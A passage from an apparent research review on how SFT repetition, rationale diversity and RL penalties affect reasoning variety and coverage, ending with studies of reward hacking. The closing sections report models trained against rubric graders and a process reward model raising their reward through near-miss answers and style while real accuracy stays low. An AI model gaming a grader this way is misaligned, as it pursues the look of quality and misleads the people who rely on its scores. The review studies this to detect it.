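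Eight passes over a dataset gave a better score after SFT than two passes, but a visibly worse score after reinforcement learning. With Mistral-NeMo-12B, accuracy after SFT kept improving up to four passes, while accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two. In one comparison using Llama3-8B, training on unrepeated data scored 5% lower on MATH-500 than training on repeated data after SFT, but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning. Some of the repeated runs in that comparison also used a larger learning rate, so repetition may not account for the whole reversal.

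A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. Kang and colleagues used GRPO with 16 attempts per question. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds is 56%. If further SFT lowers the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls below 2%, and the model will almost never get a useful signal from the question. Average accuracy can still rise during the same SFT, as it did in the fine-tuning runs by Dang and colleagues.

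Pass@64 after SFT predicted final accuracy much better than single-attempt accuracy did. Across models trained with different amounts of data and numbers of passes, its rank correlation with final accuracy was 0.95 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for single-attempt accuracy. Loss on held-out rationales did about as well, at 0.94 and 0.90. The more this loss rose during SFT, the less reinforcement learning later improved the model.

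In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both after SFT and after reinforcement learning, so they don't recommend a single pass either. Their final scores are the best from at least four runs and several checkpoints, which favors settings with more variable results. They tested only mathematics.

### Whether the findings conflict

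The studies disagree mostly because they tested their models at different stages, and a recipe that gives the best results at handoff can fall behind others after further training. Kopiczko and colleagues measured reasoning at handoff, Kang and colleagues also measured it after more training on the same skill, and Sheikh measured it after training on something else.

The rising loss on held-out rationales is a good example. Kopiczko and colleagues call it an unreliable measure of reasoning performance because accuracy at handoff improved while the loss got worse. Kang and colleagues found it was one of the two best predictors of accuracy after reinforcement learning. Both can be right because they measure accuracy at different stages. Kopiczko and colleagues did check for one lasting harm, the loss of general knowledge, and found less of it with repetition than with new data. But that test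 compares a model's knowledge before and right after the reasoning training, so it can't detect a skill that will break at the next stage.

The studies also start from models with different problems. After a single pass, Olmo3-7B often failed to finish an answer, and repetition largely fixed this. Sheikh's base model already solved almost everything once its reasoning section was open, so repetition could only do harm. A developer whose model rambles without answering gains a lot from repetition at handoff, and the fragility may be acceptable if replay or a short repair is available.

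The multiplication task is harder to reconcile with the repetition advantage. Both of its measurements are from handoff and use a fixed number of updates, and about eight passes over few examples did far worse than one pass over many. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition mainly brings out existing abilities. If so, it would help a model finish an answer but not learn a new procedure, which would explain both results. But no experiment has varied the novelty of the skill and the number of passes together.

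The advice to train until the model has memorized its texts calls for particular caution. Olmo3-7B predicted nearly all of its training tokens only after 16 passes or more, while Sheikh's models broke after about eight, and some after three. Nobody has put the models from the repetition study through a later stage of training. Nobody has given them a new solution at each pass either, which would show whether a model can learn to finish its answers without training on the same solutions repeatedly.

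### New samples of mostly familiar methods

Sheikh's result is the strongest evidence so far that several rationales per problem can do something a single one can't, since the drilled and fresh-solution models had the same problems, number of updates and accuracy at handoff. But the fresh solutions were all sampled from one model. Sheikh selected them for correctness, not for different strategies, and did not count the strategies they contained. Most may well repeat one method in different words, as random pairs of solutions usually did in the data used by Ju and colleagues.

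The experiment therefore supports varying the text of the solutions, which is easier than varying their strategy. Its result resembles the earlier finding that models forget a fact sooner after seeing it repeated word for word than after seeing it paraphrased. But a new sample can differ in its steps as well as its wording, because the model works through the problem again. The experiment did not test whether rewording alone would have made the 579 solutions varied enough to protect the drilled model.

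The harm also differs from template lock-in, because the broken model stopped reasoning too early. Sheikh drew four answers per problem and reports average accuracy but not coverage over many attempts, so the experiment doesn't show whether fresh solutions make a model better able to try a different approach.

Only the multiplication task included a deliberate mix of methods. The program that wrote its solutions used long multiplication with either number on top, conversion to base 10 and back, and a method that collects the products of digits by place. The drilled model was trained on one of these methods for each problem and the fresh-solution model on several, which is the contrast between data-level and problem-level diversity. The 20-point advantage at handoff could come from the extra methods or just from not repeating the same text. Distinguishing these explanations would require training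 another model on a new text at every visit but always with the same method.

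## Reinforcement learning on models that know several formats

Varied training data can give a model several ways to solve a problem, but the reinforcement learning that usually follows rewards only correct answers. In the simplified case that Dang and colleagues analyzed, a learner with several equally good strategies ended up using only one. Testing whether this happens in a language model requires knowing which formats the model learned beforehand, but most models are released without a full account of their training data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training their own models from scratch.

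### One format within an epoch

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. They learned from general mathematical documents and from up to three collections of solved problems, each with its own format. TinyGSM contains 12.3 million problems, and every solution is a Python function with the same name. OpenMathInstruct1 contains 1.8 million problems with Python solutions in a different layout. OpenMathInstruct2 contains 14 million problems with solutions in prose. Because the formats are distinctive, a text search can identify which one a model is using.

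Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K questions for ten epochs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A small model that knew all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's within the first epoch, and its accuracy rose fastest during that switch. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples improved by about 5%, but pass@64 fell slightly toward the end of training.

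The format the model settles on is not always the one it used most, and it is not always the one that worked best.

| Model | Formats in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | Format afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 4 passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 8 passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
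| 1 billion | All three | Prose least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Mostly prose |

In the first run, TinyGSM's share rose from 28% to nearly all of the outputs within an epoch. In the second run, the outputs shifted to the format that was less accurate at the start. Accuracy fell near the end of training and finished below that of the first run. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning, and it is template lock-in in the strict sense. Under GRPO, the same two starting models shifted to the same formats as before, and the second model's accuracy collapsed and did not recover.

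The larger model also moved away from the format that was more accurate at the start, but this may have been a good change. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to reason correctly in prose, while small ones depend on TinyGSM's simple code. Initial success rates don't show how much each format can improve with training.

Knowing more formats had mixed effects on accuracy. Among the larger models, one that had learned both TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 reached higher accuracy on GSM8K than models that had learned only code or only prose, even though it dropped the code format during training. On MATH-500, the model with TinyGSM and prose scored 43.6% after reinforcement learning, close to the 44.4% of a model with two prose collections, while a model with TinyGSM alone scored 9.6%. Transfer to harder problems therefore depended on having the prose data,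 some of which came from MATH problems, rather than on the number of formats. For the small models, repeating TinyGSM more often in pretraining raised accuracy, and the paper suggests that this may help more than adding other datasets.

### Strengthening the penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Most of the runs above used a weight of 0.001, and removing the penalty gave similar results. At a weight of 0.01, the small model still preferred TinyGSM, but some of its solutions stayed in prose. Its accuracy on one attempt was about the same as before, and pass@64 no longer fell. The same weight did not prevent convergence under GRPO, which applies the penalty differently.

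Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues also tried Expert Iteration, a close relative of STaR that keeps all the distinct correct solutions among 64 samples per problem. The preference for one format grew only mildly, probably because every round restarts from the base model. Expert Iteration was also less accurate than PPO. Starting from a model trained on eight passes of TinyGSM, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of Expert Iteration stayed below 45%.

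### How a small advantage can become total

Some algebra shows when a KL penalty should preserve several formats. Let π₀(z) be the starting model's probability of writing trace z, r(z) the reward, and b the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

Σ_z π(z) r(z) − b Σ_z π(z) log[π(z)/π₀(z)].

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one trace to another gains nothing, so r(z) − b log[π(z)/π₀(z)] must be the same for every trace. Solving for π gives

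π(z) = π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/b) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct trace gains by the same factor, exp(1/b), relative to the wrong ones. Two correct traces therefore keep their original proportions, as Dang and colleagues proved for REINFORCE, and a rare one stays rare. *SAGE* (2026) identifies this as the reason such training neglects unusual but correct solutions.

Suppose a format has success rate p. Before the division by Z, its total probability changes by a factor of

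1 + p(exp(1/b) − 1).

When b is small, this is close to p · exp(1/b), so the ratio between two formats is multiplied by about the ratio of their success rates. For success rates of 0.7 and 0.6, that factor is 1.17. If the model used both formats equally at first, it should end up using the more successful one 54% of the time and the other 46%.

This assumes that the model can pick out the correct traces within each format. If it can only choose the format and can't influence whether the solution is right, each format has a fixed average reward p, and the same derivation gives it a share proportional to its original share times exp(p/b). The ratio between the shares is then multiplied by exp((0.7 − 0.6)/b), which grows without bound as b shrinks toward zero.

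| Penalty weight b | Better format's share, selecting traces | Better format's share, selecting only the format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 53.8% | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | 53.8% | 88.1% |
| 0.01 | 53.8% | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 53.8% | nearly 100% |

Both columns use the same objective and penalty, and differ only in how finely the model can choose between formats. If a model can become accurate in both formats, the objective gives no reason to drop either. Otherwise, a lead of ten percentage points in accuracy is enough to eliminate the weaker format.

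Training probably resembles the last column at first. A model can switch formats by changing its first few tokens, but learning which calculations are right takes longer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a very limited policy, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. With b at 0.02, 99.6% of its outputs were valid, but they had lost almost all variety. Other policies of the same limited kind came much closer to the ideal distribution but produced far more invalid outputs.

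*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty above is reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's outputs. Forward KL averages over the starting model's outputs, so it heavily penalizes a model for abandoning something it used to do. The derivation suggests that direction is only part of the explanation, since reverse KL preserves both formats when the model can select individual traces.

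Forward KL does not guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that if the best strategy starts with share s and has a success rate at least Δ higher than any other, the others together keep at most b(1 − s)/Δ. For two strategies with equal starting shares and a success-rate gap of 0.1, this limit is 5% when b = 0.01 and 0.5% when b = 0.001. One strategy still dominates, though the limit is far above the share that reverse KL leaves when the model selects only the format.

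### Where real training departs from the formula

Real runs stop long before they reach the optimum. At a weight of 0.01, the format-only calculation puts the weaker format at about one output in 22,000, but the small model in *Echo Chamber* kept noticeably more prose than that. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) point out in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that the usual implementation of GRPO's penalty in effect minimizes forward KL, which should preserve more variety than PPO's penalty, but in *Echo Chamber* it preserved less.

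Success rates also change during training. Two of the runs in the first table converged on a format that was less accurate than TinyGSM at the start. With fixed success rates, both versions of the formula would have shifted probability toward TinyGSM. The formula can explain these results only if training improved the initially less accurate format faster.

The derivation also assumes that the reward of every trace is known, whereas a model learns only from the traces it samples. If it uses a format 1% of the time and makes eight attempts at a problem, the chance that the format appears at least once is only 7.7%. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that correct traces with higher initial probability are more likely to gain from training, which they call selection bias. They also describe a "reinforcement bias",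 in which the gain in probability is proportional to the initial probability. This widens the absolute gap in probability between two correct traces but leaves their ratio unchanged, so it can't by itself reduce the variety among correct solutions.

Finally, the formula treats each problem separately, but all problems share the same weights. If a model has never solved a problem, all its traces for that problem have reward 0, and under the formula their probabilities don't change. Song and colleagues checked this by counting the distinct answers that Llama and Qwen models gave to training problems they had not yet solved. The models gave fewer during reinforcement learning than the base models did in the same number of attempts. Narrowing on solved problems had spread to unsolved ones, and with repeated sampling the base models eventually solved more of the training set than the trained models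 did.

### Learning which strategy suits which problem

A model that moves toward one strategy on each problem may still use several strategies overall. The formula applies to each problem separately, so if code works best on some problems and prose on others, the optimal policy uses both. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) built a task in which each of two strategies has a clear advantage on half of the problems.

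The task is arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers 0 to 10 replaced by arbitrary symbols so that the model can't rely on familiar sums. In ordinary numbers, an evaluation problem might be to start with 7, add 3 and multiply by 4. Working forward gives 10 and then 40, which is 7 modulo 11. In an inversion problem, the model gets the steps and the final result and must find the starting number, which is easier to do by working backward and undoing each step. Both strategies can solve both kinds of problem, but the less natural one requires setting up and solving an equation.

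Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with two to five steps, using forward solutions, backward solutions or an equal mix of both. They then ran GRPO on new problems of either the same length or six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems.

| Solutions in SFT | Problem type | After SFT | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
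|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

Models trained with SFT on one strategy improved during reinforcement learning only on the problems that suited it. The model trained on both reached 95.7% overall, compared with 58.3% and 50.8% for the single-strategy models. The two-strategy model at first chose between the strategies more or less at random. Within about 40 training steps it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion, then became more accurate at each. This is the clearest case so far of varied rationales in SFT producing a large gain in competence after reinforcement learning.

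The training data contained both strategies, but each problem appeared with only one, chosen at random. In the experiment with prose and code, that arrangement led models to commit to one mode per problem for no good reason. Reinforcement learning could correct such choices here because the two types of problem are easy to tell apart and the wrong strategy usually fails. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also started from the best SFT checkpoint, which may have limited how entrenched the arbitrary choices were. They did not test a mixture with both strategies for every problem.

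Their results also show how easily routing can look like collapse. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the model's solutions used forward reasoning, but it still solved nearly all problems of both types. Someone who counted strategies without looking at the problems would have thought the model was converging on one template.

Routing might partly explain the result in *Echo Chamber*, if one format really was best on almost every GSM8K problem. But it can't explain the run that settled on the worse format, and it gives no reason for pass@64 to fall. Separating the two explanations would require test problems that clearly favor the suppressed format, which GSM8K was not designed to include.

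Routing is not guaranteed even in the arithmetic task. With a learning rate five times higher, the model that knew both strategies finished at 51% to 54% in three of four settings and at 96% in the fourth. A model that worked forward on every problem would score about 54%, so the three low scores suggest that the model collapsed onto one strategy. But training may instead have become unstable, since the backward-only model fell to 14% in one of the same settings.

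Reinforcement learning never produced a strategy that was missing from the SFT data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw the same limit with problems made of several linked parts. When the SFT data included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without two-part problems in the data, the model made no progress, although it could solve each part alone. They note that other researchers have seen models learn to combine skills during reinforcement learning, so this limit may depend on the task.

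### Training on problems the model has already solved

The study that attributed most of the lost coverage in RLVR to overtraining supports this with a short calculation. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Raising p slightly increases pass@k at a rate of

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is 0, about 20 when p is 0.01, and practically zero when p is 1/8. A typical training run makes eight attempts per problem. A single success suggests a success rate of around 1/8, which is already enough for a pass@256 of nearly 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1, but it has almost nothing to add to coverage. (The true rate could be much lower than 1/8 if the one success was lucky.)

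*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through 20 epochs on the MATH training set. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training was on problems it could already solve. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable.

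The calculation explains why the extra training doesn't improve coverage, but not why coverage falls. Song and colleagues' finding that narrowing on solved problems spreads to other problems can explain the fall. The timing in *Echo Chamber* also fits this explanation. The model switched to one format in the first epoch, but its pass@64 fell only near the end of the ten epochs, so prolonged training may have reduced coverage more than the loss of the other formats did.

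The paper's remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by the expected gain in pass@k from further training, given the number of successes in eight attempts. In the main experiments, the weights are 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. Problems with four or more successes get no update. When all eight attempts fail, there is no correct solution to reinforce, so training lowers the probability of the sampled wrong solutions, which makes other solutions more likely.

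| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Reduced weight on correct attempts, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0% | 96.6% | 9.1% | 53.3% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG scored one or two points lower than GRPO on pass@1 but kept or improved the base model's coverage. The ten-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30. BBG also reduces the weight on correct attempts, so its results don't come from choosing problems alone. On MATH-500, stopping that simpler method early recovered all the lost coverage.

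These remedies preserve coverage without changing the rationales in the training data, which weakens the case that more varied data is necessary. The results do not show whether the model kept several strategies. The study also used only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

### Rewarding unlikely correct solutions

Another way to preserve variety during reinforcement learning is to reward it directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only resists this push. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which leads to shares proportional to reward. If the outcomes were the two formats with success rates of 0.7 and 0.6, their shares would be 54% and 46%, the same as under ideal trace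 selection with equal starting shares.

Gai and colleagues instead change the reward according to whether a solution is correct. In their theoretical version, a correct trace receives its usual reward minus γ log π₀(z). Because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, unlikely correct traces get the largest bonus. Under the earlier formula, the probability of a correct trace then becomes proportional to π₀(z) raised to the power 1 − γ/b. Suppose one correct solution to the theatre problem starts with probability 0.3 and another with 0.1. Ordinary training keeps their ratio at 3. When γ is half of b, the ratio drops to 1.73, and when γ equals b, the two solutions become equally likely.

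The method does the opposite for wrong traces, so it never rewards a mistake for being unusual. The practical version, DS-GRPO, uses the current model's probabilities instead of the base model's. The table shows how pass@k changed relative to the base model, in percentage points.

| Attempts | GRPO | DS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 16 | +7.45 | +7.41 |
| 128 | +10.25 | +9.81 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
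| 4,096 | −2.58 | +1.91 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

DS-GRPO was better than GRPO at one attempt, and it was still above the base model at 8,192 attempts, where GRPO had fallen below it. Between 16 and 128 attempts DS-GRPO was slightly worse than GRPO, an exception to the paper's general claim that it does better at every number of attempts. Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, Gai and colleagues report gains over GRPO of 0.2 to 2.9 points at one attempt and 0.5 to 6.7 points at 64 attempts.

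The bonus is based on the probability of a whole text, so it doesn't distinguish a new strategy from an unusual wording of the old one. Longer texts also tend to have lower probabilities, so a model could earn the bonus by being wordy. The improved coverage suggests that at least some of the added variety was useful.

The benefit of variety also depends on the problems. Gai and colleagues tested a cruder bonus that encourages randomness in all outputs, right or wrong, and compared its effect with the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5 solutions, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7. In Countdown, where players combine given numbers to reach a target, it raised pass@8 by 1.0% on an easier version with 6.5 solutions and by 3.4% on the standard version with 15.7. Four tasks are too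 few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Ju and colleagues' finding that varied solutions helped little on random problems, many of which seemed to have only one strategy.

### Rewarding different answers or different openings

Song and colleagues reward variety in final answers, which are easy to compare. Their Batch method penalizes each attempt according to how many others in the same group of eight gave the same answer. On problems the model had not yet solved, Batch produced 5.4 distinct answers per group, compared with 4.8 under GRPO. On solved problems, both produced about 2.3. Batch generally improved pass@k up to 32 attempts, the most tested, and it preserved more coverage late in training than a related method that rewards answers the model has rarely given before. But two correct solutions to the theatre problem both end in 320, so rewarding different answers gives no credit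 for using a second method.

*Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewards differences in the reasoning itself. Its model can pause within a response to write two lines of reasoning and then summarize both. When the model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, GPT-5-mini judged 62% of these pairs to be near-duplicates. The paper's method, Diverse Parallel Thinking (DPT), adds a small reward when the two lines begin with different words. It applies this reward in only two of every ten training steps, so that training doesn't favor superficial differences over correct answers.

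The next table compares the AIME 2025 results of DPT, plain GRPO and Parallel-R1. Parallel-R1 uses the same parallel format as DPT but has no diversity reward. All three started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 33.3% | 48.3% | 56.0% |
| Parallel-R1 | 18.3% | 38.5% | 47.9% | 50.9% |
| DPT | 18.5% | 40.2% | 49.2% | 57.0% |

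The diversity reward improved coverage by 6.1 points over Parallel-R1 at 256 attempts but hardly changed accuracy at one attempt. Compared with plain GRPO, the gain at 256 attempts was only one point, or less than a third of a problem on a 30-problem test. DPT therefore seems mainly to restore coverage that was lost with the parallel format. The largest gain Qian and colleagues highlight, 6.2 points at 16 attempts on AIME 2024, is also uncertain, because the paper gives DPT's score as 43.3% in one table and 40.2% in another.

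The two lines of reasoning shared far fewer words after DPT, and GPT-5-mini also rated their strategies as more different. But a model can get the reward by starting one with "We" and the other with "Let", then multiplying the same numbers in both. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that different openings can lead to the same strategy and that solutions with the same opening can diverge later.

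## Templated reasoning in agents and under step-by-step grading

Rewarding different openings adds variety among attempts at the same problem, but a model whose attempts vary a lot can still write much the same things on every problem. *RAGEN-2* found this failure, called template collapse, in language models trained as agents. Graders that score the steps of a rationale have a related weakness, because text that looks like reasoning can score well without solving anything.

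### Varied text that ignores the problem

Suppose a model plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, and writes a sentence of reasoning before each move. It picks the sentence at random from eight stock ones, such as "I should study the board before I push anything" and "Let me plan a safe route for the box". Sampling it many times on one board produces varied reasoning, but the same eight sentences turn up on every board, and none mentions where the box is.

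Information theory separates the two kinds of variety. If X is the problem and Z is the reasoning, then

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z).

H(Z) is the diversity of all the reasoning pooled together, and H(Z | X) is the diversity within a problem. The last term, the mutual information or input dependence, measures how much you can learn about a problem from its reasoning. Here are three models that are given four boards and use the eight sentences equally often overall.

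| How the model picks a sentence | Diversity within a problem | Input dependence | Boards identified from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two sentences that it uses only for that board | 1 bit | 2 bits | 100% |
| Half the time from those two, otherwise from all eight | 2.55 bits | 0.45 bits | 62.5% |
| Always from all eight | 3 bits | 0 bits | 25% (chance) |

A developer who monitored only diversity within a problem would rank the last model first. *RAGEN-2* proves a general rule that explains the middle row. If a share α of the outputs comes from a pool that doesn't depend on the problem, input dependence falls to at most 1 − α times its earlier value. In the example, that limit is 1 bit, and the actual value is lower.

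Varied training data could teach the same habit. A paraphrasing model might write several differently worded solutions to each problem but open every solution in the dataset with one of the same few sentences, which carry no information about the problem.

### Estimating input dependence

Nobody can list all the texts a real model might write, so *RAGEN-2* estimates input dependence from the training batch. It takes a piece of reasoning z that the model wrote for problem xᵢ and calculates how probable the same text would have been for each of the P problems in the batch. The score is

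(1/|z|) · [log p(z | xᵢ) − log((1/P) Σⱼ p(z | xⱼ))],

where |z| is the number of tokens. It is zero when the text fits every problem equally well. For the first model in the table, a sentence has probability 1/2 on its own board and 1/8 on average over the four boards. The ratio is 4, which is 2 bits before dividing by length. The test that picks the right problem out of 64 uses the same probabilities, and neither measure needs a second model.

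High input dependence doesn't rule out template lock-in, because the measure only detects reasoning that ignores the problem, which is one form of lock-in. A model that always solves the theatre problem day by day copies the numbers 15, 25 and 8 into its reasoning, so the text is easy to match to the question. The model would pass this test even if it used the day-by-day method on problems where that method fails.

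### Weak rewards as the proposed cause

The seven tasks in *RAGEN-2* are Sokoban, a walk across a slippery frozen lake, math questions that allow several tries, the Countdown numbers game, web search questions, online shopping, and programming. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 rounds, with 16 attempts at each of eight problems per round. In ordinary training, input dependence fell well before the success rate did, while diversity within a problem stayed high. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments where the researchers tracked its length.

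Their explanation starts from the way reinforcement learning compares attempts. An attempt pushes the model in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the average for that problem. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the task gives no direction at all. Writing Var(R | x) for the variance of the reward on problem x, the paper proves that the size of the task's push is at most

C · √Var(R | x),

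where C depends on the model and the problem. The training objective usually also includes a KL penalty and a bonus for entropy, which act on every problem whether or not the rewards differ. When the researchers sorted problems into six groups by reward variance, the push from the task grew with the variance, and the push from these two terms stayed flat. They conclude that on problems with nearly equal rewards, the general-purpose terms dominate and wear away the differences between problems.

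A direct test partly supports this. Four Sokoban models each trained on a different quarter of the problems, ranked by reward variance. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter had a success rate of 21.1% and an input-dependence score of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the model trained on the lowest-variance quarter. However, a model also learns little about the game from problems with nearly equal rewards, so the weaker play may not come from templated reasoning.

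The role of the KL penalty is also unclear. It pulls the model toward its starting point, where the reasoning still depended on the problem, and an appendix argues that a model close to its starting point must have similar input dependence. In the paper's plots, runs that used KL or entropy regularization as the intervention kept input dependence stable, though the regularization rarely raised it or clearly improved success. This stability is hard to reconcile with the claim that these terms erode input dependence.

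### Filtering by reward variance

The remedy is to skip problems whose attempts earn similar rewards. In each round, the method ranks the problems by reward variance and keeps the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total variance. If five problems have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it keeps the first two.

With PPO, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on the frozen lake. It made almost no difference on mathematics and Countdown, where the model already scored above 92%. Across 40 combinations of task and training setup, success rose in 30 and fell in 8, by at most 3 points. The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain, because other comparisons with the same model show increases from 15.6% to 23.6% and from 17% to 38%.

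*RAGEN-2* argues that input dependence is a better warning sign than entropy. Across runs, the rank correlation with success was 0.39 for its best measure of input dependence and between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy. A correlation of 0.39 allows many exceptions, and several appear in the paper's Sokoban experiments.

| Problems kept for training | Best success rate | Input dependence | Entropy | Training collapsed |
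|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 0.54 | 2.76 | yes |
| Those with 90% of the reward variance | 38% | 0.84 | 1.64 | no |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 0.36 | 3.01 | no |
| The half with the lowest variance | 29% | 0.47 | 5.31 | no |
| Selected by length of reasoning | 16% | 0.91 | 1.65 | yes |

The most successful run had lower input dependence than the run with no filter, and the run with the highest input dependence collapsed. Training on the least informative half of the problems also beat training on all of them, which the explanation doesn't predict. These differences may be due to chance, since the table includes no repeated runs.

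The filter also favors different problems from Bayesian Boundary Gating, the method that preserved coverage in RLVR by updating mainly on unsolved problems. With eight attempts and a reward of 0 or 1, the reward variance is highest at four successes, where Bayesian Boundary Gating stops updating, and zero at no successes, where it gives the most weight. Bayesian Boundary Gating is meant to increase the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, while the filter is meant to make agents succeed more often, so a developer can't assume that a remedy for templated reasoning will also protect coverage.

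None of these runs varied the rationales in the training data, so they don't test rationale diversity as a defense. They do show that more randomness can't replace reasoning that responds to the specific problem. Changing the entropy bonus mostly changed how much the responses to a single problem varied, and setting it too high made training unstable.

### Rubric scores that rise faster than quality

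In *RAGEN-2*, outputs with almost perfect formatting could still depend little on the input, so a format check would have missed the problem. A grader that reads the content should do better. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a model trains against such a grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers on the same criteria.

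Their main measure covers only criteria that the grader has just begun to credit. If there are 100 equally weighted criteria of this kind and the whole panel rejects 39, the rate of wrong credit is 39%.

| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
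| Wrong credit during training, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong credit during training, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

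Most of the errors came from answers that nearly met the criterion. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the grader filled in something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

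The rubric itself was the second problem, and a better grader didn't solve it. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

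Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded inclusion too much. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers met a growing share of the inclusion criteria, from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and nobody has retrained the model with reweighted rubrics to test whether the weighting was the cause. Each setting also had only one training run, and the criteria applied to finished answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about individual steps of reasoning.

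### A step score above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems from AIME 2024. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, which rates each step. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of the answers were right. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style.

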